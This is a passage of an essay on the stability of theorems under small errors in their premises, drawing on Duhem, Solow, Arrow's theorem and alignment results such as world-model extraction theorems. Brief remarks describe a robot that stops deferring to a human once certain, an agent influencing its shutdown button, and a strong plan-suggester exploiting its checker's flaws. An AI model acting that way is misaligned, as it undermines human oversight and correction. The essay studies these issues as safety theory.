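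Duhem's example of a useless deduction came from Jacques Hadamard, who had studied a particle sliding without friction on a surface shaped like a bull's head, with the horns and ears stretched to infinity. Some paths stay in a bounded region forever, but an arbitrarily small change to the starting position and velocity can send the particle off to infinity, so however precisely a physicist measures the start of a bounded path, the measurement also fits paths that escape. Duhem suspected that the question of whether the planets will always stay near the Sun might have the same problem. He thought the question was meaningful to mathematicians, but that physicists might never be able to use the answer.

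Fletcher turns this into a general principle. We may infer that the world has some property of a model only if all sufficiently similar models have that property too. He derives the principle from three commitments:

- We may infer only what is true in every model that represents the situation equally well.
- Models are similar when the situations they represent are similar.
- If we are justified in inferring something about a situation, it is also true of sufficiently similar situations, because we never represent a situation perfectly.

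Suppose someone justifiably infers from a model that a situation has some property. By the third commitment, similar situations also have the property, and by the second, similar models represent those situations. Any of those models could have been used equally well, so by the first commitment they must all have the property.

The third commitment is the most open to doubt, and Fletcher says it is more like a generalisation from experience than the other two are. Some quantities, such as the number of rabbits in a litter, seem to involve no imprecision. Fletcher replies that each value of a count is close only to itself, so there are no nearby values to worry about. The number of steps in an agent's run is also a count.

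Stability is necessary for trusting a theorem's conclusion about a real system, but it isn't sufficient, because a stable conclusion can still be false if the system is too far from the model. Requiring stability also means we are hardly ever justified in inferring that a model is exactly right, since that conclusion would be false if the system differed even slightly from the model.

### Crucial assumptions

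Solow instead asked that assumptions be reasonably realistic if the conclusions depend on them sensitively. He called such assumptions "crucial". A theorist can therefore keep a sensitive premise if there is good evidence for it. Solow added that the same assumption can be crucial in one theory and harmless in another. For example, transport costs were a negligible complication in David Ricardo's theory of trade, but essential to Johann Heinrich von Thünen's theory of how land use changes with distance from a town.

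In a later essay, Solow applied the same standard to growth models that assume constant returns to capital, which he called "a very nonrobust assumption". Suppose that capital starts at 1 and grows each year by 0.03*K*^*a*, where *K* is the amount of capital. If *a* is exactly 1, capital grows at 3% forever. If *a* is 1.05, capital becomes infinite after about 667 years, and if *a* is 0.95, the growth rate has fallen to 1.5% by then and keeps falling towards zero. After only a century, the growth rate is 3.5% when *a* is 1.05 and 2.6% when *a* is 0.95. The assumption is crucial for a claim about permanent growth but much less so for a forecast of the next few decades.

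Neither standard implies the other. A robot that assigns probability 0.99 to a good outcome and 0.01 to an equally bad one defers to a human who errs less than 1% of the time. This result meets Duhem's standard because small errors in the numbers leave the conclusion true. It doesn't meet Solow's until someone has evidence that the human errs that rarely. Proving that a margin exists is not enough, since a user also has to know whether the real error is inside it.

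### The stability dogma

Andronov, Pontryagin and other early theorists of dynamical systems went further than Duhem and required good models to be structurally stable. John Guckenheimer and Philip Holmes called this the "stability dogma" in 1983 and argued that its logic was faulty. In Fletcher's account, the dogma confuses what we can infer from a model with what can exist. Guckenheimer and Holmes proposed instead that the physically relevant properties of a system are those that survive perturbation, even if its other properties do not. Vilela Mendes (2016), in *The Stability of Physical Theories Principle*, similarly expects that only a model's robust properties have a chance of being observed.

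The difference matters because, as Smale showed, some models have no structurally stable model near them. The dogma would forbid all such models, while the weaker rule would let theorists use any of their conclusions that hold under small changes to the model. In a similar dispute in climate science, some philosophers and scientists argue, partly from results about structural stability, that small errors in the structure of nonlinear models make quantitative prediction impossible. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) point out that this would undermine much of climate science if it were true, and examine the arguments for it.

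Alignment theorists can likewise reject a conclusion without rejecting the model it came from. In the three-step shutdown model, for example, they can drop the claim that the agent sacrifices nothing to influence its button but keep the bound on how much it sacrifices.

### What a universal rule would cost

A fragile theorem can still be useful if nobody relies on it to predict how a real system will behave. Fletcher's principle doesn't necessarily cover models that show how something could happen or that suggest new hypotheses. The original FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, was a model of this kind, and Critch's version for real computers came later. Aumann published his agreement theorem in 1976, and Monderer and Samet's version for nearly common knowledge appeared in 1989. If a journal had insisted on an error bound in 1976, it might have delayed the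 1989 result.

A result's collapse can also be informative. In the off-switch game, the robot stops deferring to a fallible human once it is certain what the human wants, which shows that its reason to defer comes from uncertainty. In other cases, engineers can make a premise exactly true, for example by running identical copies of a program.

The test is also easy to pass if the theorist can choose the measure of closeness. If every premise counts as close only to itself, every theorem is structurally stable. That measure suits quantities that come in whole numbers, such as the number of rabbits in a litter, but a theorist who used it for rewards would prove nothing about the effect of small errors in them.

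Restricting the set of premises can have a similar effect, as it does when geophysicists infer the density of the Earth's interior from earthquake waves. Suppose two layers have densities *a* and *b*, and the instruments measure *a* + *b* = 2 and *a* + 1.001*b* = 2.001. Then both densities are 1. If the second reading is 2.002 instead, *a* is 0 and *b* is 2, so an error of 0.001 changes both densities by 1. Geophysicists avoid this by *regularisation*, ruling out or penalising implausible solutions. If they assume that the densities differ by at most 0.1, the closest allowed fit to the new readings is *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 1.05.

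Fletcher sees regularisation as a good example of how scientists follow the principle of stability, but regularisation works only if the excluded solutions are implausible. If one layer really had twice the density of the other, the geophysicists would get a stable but wrong answer. Learning a person's reward from their behaviour is the same kind of problem, and Hong and colleagues obtained their error bound by ruling out strange human behaviour. An author who restores stability this way should say what the restriction excludes.

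### Robustness to scale

Alignment researchers have had their own version of this debate. Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, says that a proposal for an AI should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the AI's capabilities change. He describes three kinds of robustness:

- *Scaling up.* The proposal doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. One way to check is to imagine that the AI fully maximises whatever it is optimising.
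- *Scaling down.* The proposal doesn't depend on the AI being powerful enough. Suppose an AI acts on predictions of what people would approve of, and each prediction feeds into the next. If each is right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, a chain of 100 gives the right result only 37% of the time.
- *Relative scale.* The proposal doesn't depend on different parts of the system being about equally powerful. If one part suggests plans and another looks for flaws in them, a much stronger suggester may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

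Robustness to scaling down is close to Duhem's demand, applied to the premise that an agent is perfectly capable. Robustness to scaling up is a stronger requirement, because capabilities can grow by a large factor while a margin covers only small changes. For example, the window of safe shutdown payoffs narrows as an agent finds easier ways to influence its shutdown button, so a safe payoff can become unsafe. An author should therefore calculate both the current margin and how it changes with capability.

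Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* does not make robustness a requirement, and allows that developers may have to depend on systems that are not very robust, as long as they realise it and are careful not to push them too far. One commenter saw little need for robustness to scaling down if experiments could show that a component was well above the level at which the system would fail. Another worried that people would scrap flawed ideas that others could have repaired. *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes how its author had only recently come to see the importance of this kind of robustness.

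Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* warns against choosing a premise because it makes a proof possible. Cryptographers can assume that an attacker has limited computing power, but nobody yet knows a useful limit on how strongly an AI might optimise the world. Conjecture calls simply assuming such a limit to get a proof "not an argument, just a wish". A researcher can instead find a solution that needs no limit, find evidence for a limit, or enforce one.

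The same post points out that systems can fail in ways their formal models leave out. For example, attackers have extracted secrets from computers by measuring a processor's power consumption, which most formal security models omit. A stability test covers only the errors that the theorist has thought to represent, so perturbing every premise of such a model would not reveal the problem.

Many errors are easy to represent, though. A proof about training might assume that a network reduces its loss continuously, whereas real training takes steps of a fixed size. If the loss is *cx*²/2 for a parameter *x*, a step of size η multiplies *x* by 1 − η*c*, so training converges only if η is below 2/*c*. That limit is 2 if *c* is 1 but 0.002 if *c* is 1,000, so in a large network the direction with the largest *c* sets the limit. Stating the limit alongside the proof would give engineers something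 they could check.

### Impossibility theorems

Impossibility theorems are worth testing for stability too, even though they offer no reassurance. If something is impossible only when every condition is met exactly, designers may be able to come close to meeting them all and get nearly everything they want. Economists and mathematicians have studied this question in detail for Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting.

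A voting rule here takes each voter's ranking of three or more alternatives and decides, for every pair, which one the group prefers. Arrow considered three conditions:

- *Transitivity*: if the group prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's preference between A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.
- *Unanimity*: if every voter prefers A to B, so does the group.

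Arrow proved that when voters rank at least three options, only a dictatorship, where the group's ranking is always that of one particular voter, meets three conditions: the group's ranking is always consistent, it puts A above B whenever every voter does, and its order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two. Majority rule meets the last two but can produce cycles. If three voters have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the three voters pick their rankings at random, a cycle comes up in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6% of the time.

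Suppose a designer would accept a rule that produced a cycle once in a million elections. If each of *n* voters picks at random from the six rankings of three alternatives, there are 6ⁿ equally likely combinations of rankings. Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a non-dictatorial rule meeting the other two conditions produces a cycle in at least one of them. The guaranteed probability of a cycle is about one in 60 million with 10 voters and less than one in 10⁷⁷ with 100. Arrow's result has a positive margin for any fixed number of voters, but the margin almost disappears in a large electorate, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out a fair rule that almost never produces a cycle.

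Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, ruled this out. He first described all the rules that meet independence and never produce cycles. Such a rule sorts the alternatives into groups and always ranks the groups in the same order, whatever the votes. Within a group of three or more, it copies or reverses one voter's ranking, and within a pair it can do anything that depends on the votes. Mossel then proved that if a rule meets independence and produces cycles with a probability below

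δ = exp(−*C*/ε²¹),

it differs from one of these rules in less than a share *k*²ε of cases. Here *k* is the number of alternatives and *C* is a constant. The number of voters doesn't appear, so a larger electorate doesn't help.

This δ is extremely small for any useful ε. Keller's *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2010) improved it to a constant times (ε/*k*²)³ and reduced the difference between the rules to ε. Keller also showed that the cube is the right power, up to logarithmic factors. According to Mossel, Gil Kalai had already proved a linear bound for three alternatives and *balanced* rules, under which each alternative in a pair wins exactly half the time.

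An example shows why a linear bound fails without balance. Suppose a rule always ranks A above B. It also ranks A above C, and C above B, unless an unusually large majority disagrees, which happens in 1% of cases for each pair. A cycle requires both exceptions, with the group preferring C to A and B to C. But voters who prefer C to A also tend to prefer C to B, so the two exceptions rarely coincide. The probability of both is roughly 0.01³, or one in a million, compared with one in 10,000 if they were independent. The nearest rule that never produces cycles differs from this one in about 1% of cases, which is 10,000 times the probability of a cycle.

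Even so, this rule is not the fair one the designer wanted, because B can never beat A. A corollary of Mossel's theorem is that if every alternative has a reasonable chance of beating every other, and the rule isn't close to a dictatorship, the probability of a cycle is at least δ.

These results assume random voters. Mossel extends his theorem to some other distributions, but the exponent of ε in his formula rises from 21 to 203 if the rarest ranking has a probability of one in twenty instead of one in six. If some rankings never occur, there is no bound, and the impossibility can disappear. For example, if an odd number of voters all see the candidates on a scale from left to right and nobody ranks the middle candidate last, majority rule never produces a cycle. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (2009) mentions another natural way to relax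 the theorem, which is to look for rules that never produce cycles and satisfy independence in most cases.

Arrow's impossibility is therefore robust to rare cycles but not to every change in how people vote. Stability matters for alignment theorems too. The proof about the courier between warring countries still holds under small errors in the payoffs, so designers can't avoid its conclusion by changing the payoffs slightly. Even if Yao's claim that safe policies have measure zero were true, it wouldn't stop designers from getting close enough to one.

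### Theorems that come with error terms

Some theorems cover the approximate case from the start. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent whose regret stays below some bound, over a large enough set of changes to its environment, must have learned an approximate causal model. A *causal model* describes which variables influence which, so it can predict the effect of interfering with one of them. For optimal agents the model is exact.

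A simple example shows how a limit on regret becomes a limit on the model's error. An agent on a farm decides whether to water a crop. Watering costs 1 and saves 5 if the soil is dry, so it is worthwhile if the probability of dry soil is above 0.2. An experimenter dries the soil artificially in a fraction *q* of cases and tells the agent what *q* is. If an optimal agent starts watering when *q* reaches 0.1, its probability *p* that the soil is dry naturally must satisfy

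0.1 + 0.9*p* = 0.2,

which makes *p* about 0.111. If the agent can lose up to 0.05 per decision, it might switch when the total probability is anywhere from 0.19 to 0.21, so *p* could be between 0.100 and 0.122. Halving the permitted regret halves that range. If the experimenter repeats the test with a heater running, the difference shows how much the agent thinks heat dries the soil.

John Wentworth and David Lorell have proved results of this kind while studying when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's, for instance an AI's into a human's. A *natural latent* is a variable that accounts for everything two parts of the world have in common, and that an observer can work out from either part alone. The language of a letter torn in half is a rough example, because either half reveals it.

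Suppose another observer has a variable Λ that accounts for everything the two halves have in common. Λ must then determine the language. Otherwise the halves would still have the language in common once Λ was known. The approximate version measures uncertainty in bits. If the two halves alone leave uncertainties of at most ε₁ and ε₂ about the language, and the halves share at most ε₃ bits of information once Λ is known, then Λ leaves an uncertainty of at most

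ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

To see why, suppose Λ is known. The first half then reveals at most ε₂ + ε₃ bits about the language, where ε₃ bounds the information the two halves share and ε₂ bounds the uncertainty left after reading the second half. Reading the first half leaves at most ε₁ bits of uncertainty, so Λ alone leaves at most ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃. If the errors are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 bits, Λ leaves at most 0.04 bits, which for two possible languages is about the same as a 0.4% chance of being wrong. The error in the conclusion is therefore no larger than the sum of the errors in the premises. These are averages, however, so the language of a few unusual letters could still be very unclear.

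### A procedure

Whether a theorem needs a stability test depends on how people use it. If an author or a reader offers it as a reason to trust a real system, they should test it. If it is meant to explain a mechanism or start a line of work, it is enough to say that the margin is zero or unknown. The test has five steps:

1. Name the space of premises, including those that are usually left implicit.
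2. Choose a measure of distance that matches the errors real systems make.
3. Find the margin, or a counterexample arbitrarily close to the stated premises.
4. Report how the error in the conclusion grows with the error in the premises, and with whatever else affects it, such as the time horizon, the number of states or the agent's capability.
5. Say whether engineers can make any exact premise exactly true.

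The main theorem of *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a sequel to the causal result, is a good one to test for stability. Under the theorem, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and a tester can extract that model from the agent's choices.

The theorem's first premise is about the agent's competence at achieving goals. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, where *n* is the goal's *depth*. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible. The other premises are that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, that every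 state is reachable from every other, and that the agent observes the state fully and never chooses at random. Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent is rational.

The failure rate measures an agent's distance from perfect performance by its worst case over all goals, but real agents are good at some things and bad at others. Suppose an environment has 1,000 transitions, and a tester sets the same number of goals about each. An agent that does perfectly on 999 of them and ignores the last has an average failure rate of at most 0.1%. Yet its choices may reveal nothing about the last transition, so a small average failure rate doesn't guarantee an accurate model of every transition. A low average reward error has the same weakness. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses this by proving a separate guarantee for each transition, based only on goals that depend on it. A failure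 on one transition then leaves the guarantees for the others intact.

**The margin.** If the true probability of a transition is *P*, the error of the extracted model is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For any failure rate below 100%, this goes to zero as *n* grows. For example, a lever might pay out half the time, and before pulling it 100 times, an agent must commit either to getting at most *k* payouts or to getting more than *k*. A perfect agent chooses whichever is more likely, so it switches when *k* reaches 50, and the tester learns that the probability is about 0.5. An agent with a failure rate of 10% can choose the less likely option only if it is at least 0.9 times as likely as the other. The two options are closest in likelihood at *k* = 49 and *k* = 50, where the ratio is 0.85, so this agent switches at the same point as the perfect one. The agent must return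 to the lever before each pull, so 100 pulls need a depth of about 201.

| Failure rate | Where the agent might switch | Possible error in the lever example | Theorem's bound at depth 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | about 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 50 | about 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 48 to 52 | about 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 43 to 57 | about 0.07 | 0.16 |

The theorem fails for agents that care only about the next step. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities. If it prefers one lever to another, the tester learns which pays out more often but not how often either does. Depth 2 is barely better, because the bound for the lever is 0.71.

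Halving the error takes about four times the depth. For a small failure rate and a large depth, the error shrinks faster than the general bound suggests, and is of the order of δ/√*n* plus 1/*n*. But if a transition has a probability of one in a thousand, the error bound at depth 201 is about 0.003, so an agent could meet the premises while treating the event as impossible. Getting the error down to a tenth of the event's probability would take a depth of about 200,000. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that a capable agent has learned about rare accidents, which are often what a safety team most needs to know about.

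Engineers can make most of the other premises exactly true in a simulator, where they write the transition rules and can show the agent the full state. They can also remove randomness from the agent by always taking its most probable action. The proof uses only a small subset of the goals, so a tester could measure the agent's competence on those directly. The competence premise doesn't have to hold exactly. In experiments, Richens and colleagues extracted accurate models even from agents that strongly violated it, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. Outside a simulator, agents rarely see the whole state and transition probabilities drift. The formula has no term for either, so someone would have to derive one before using the theorem to judge a deployed agent.
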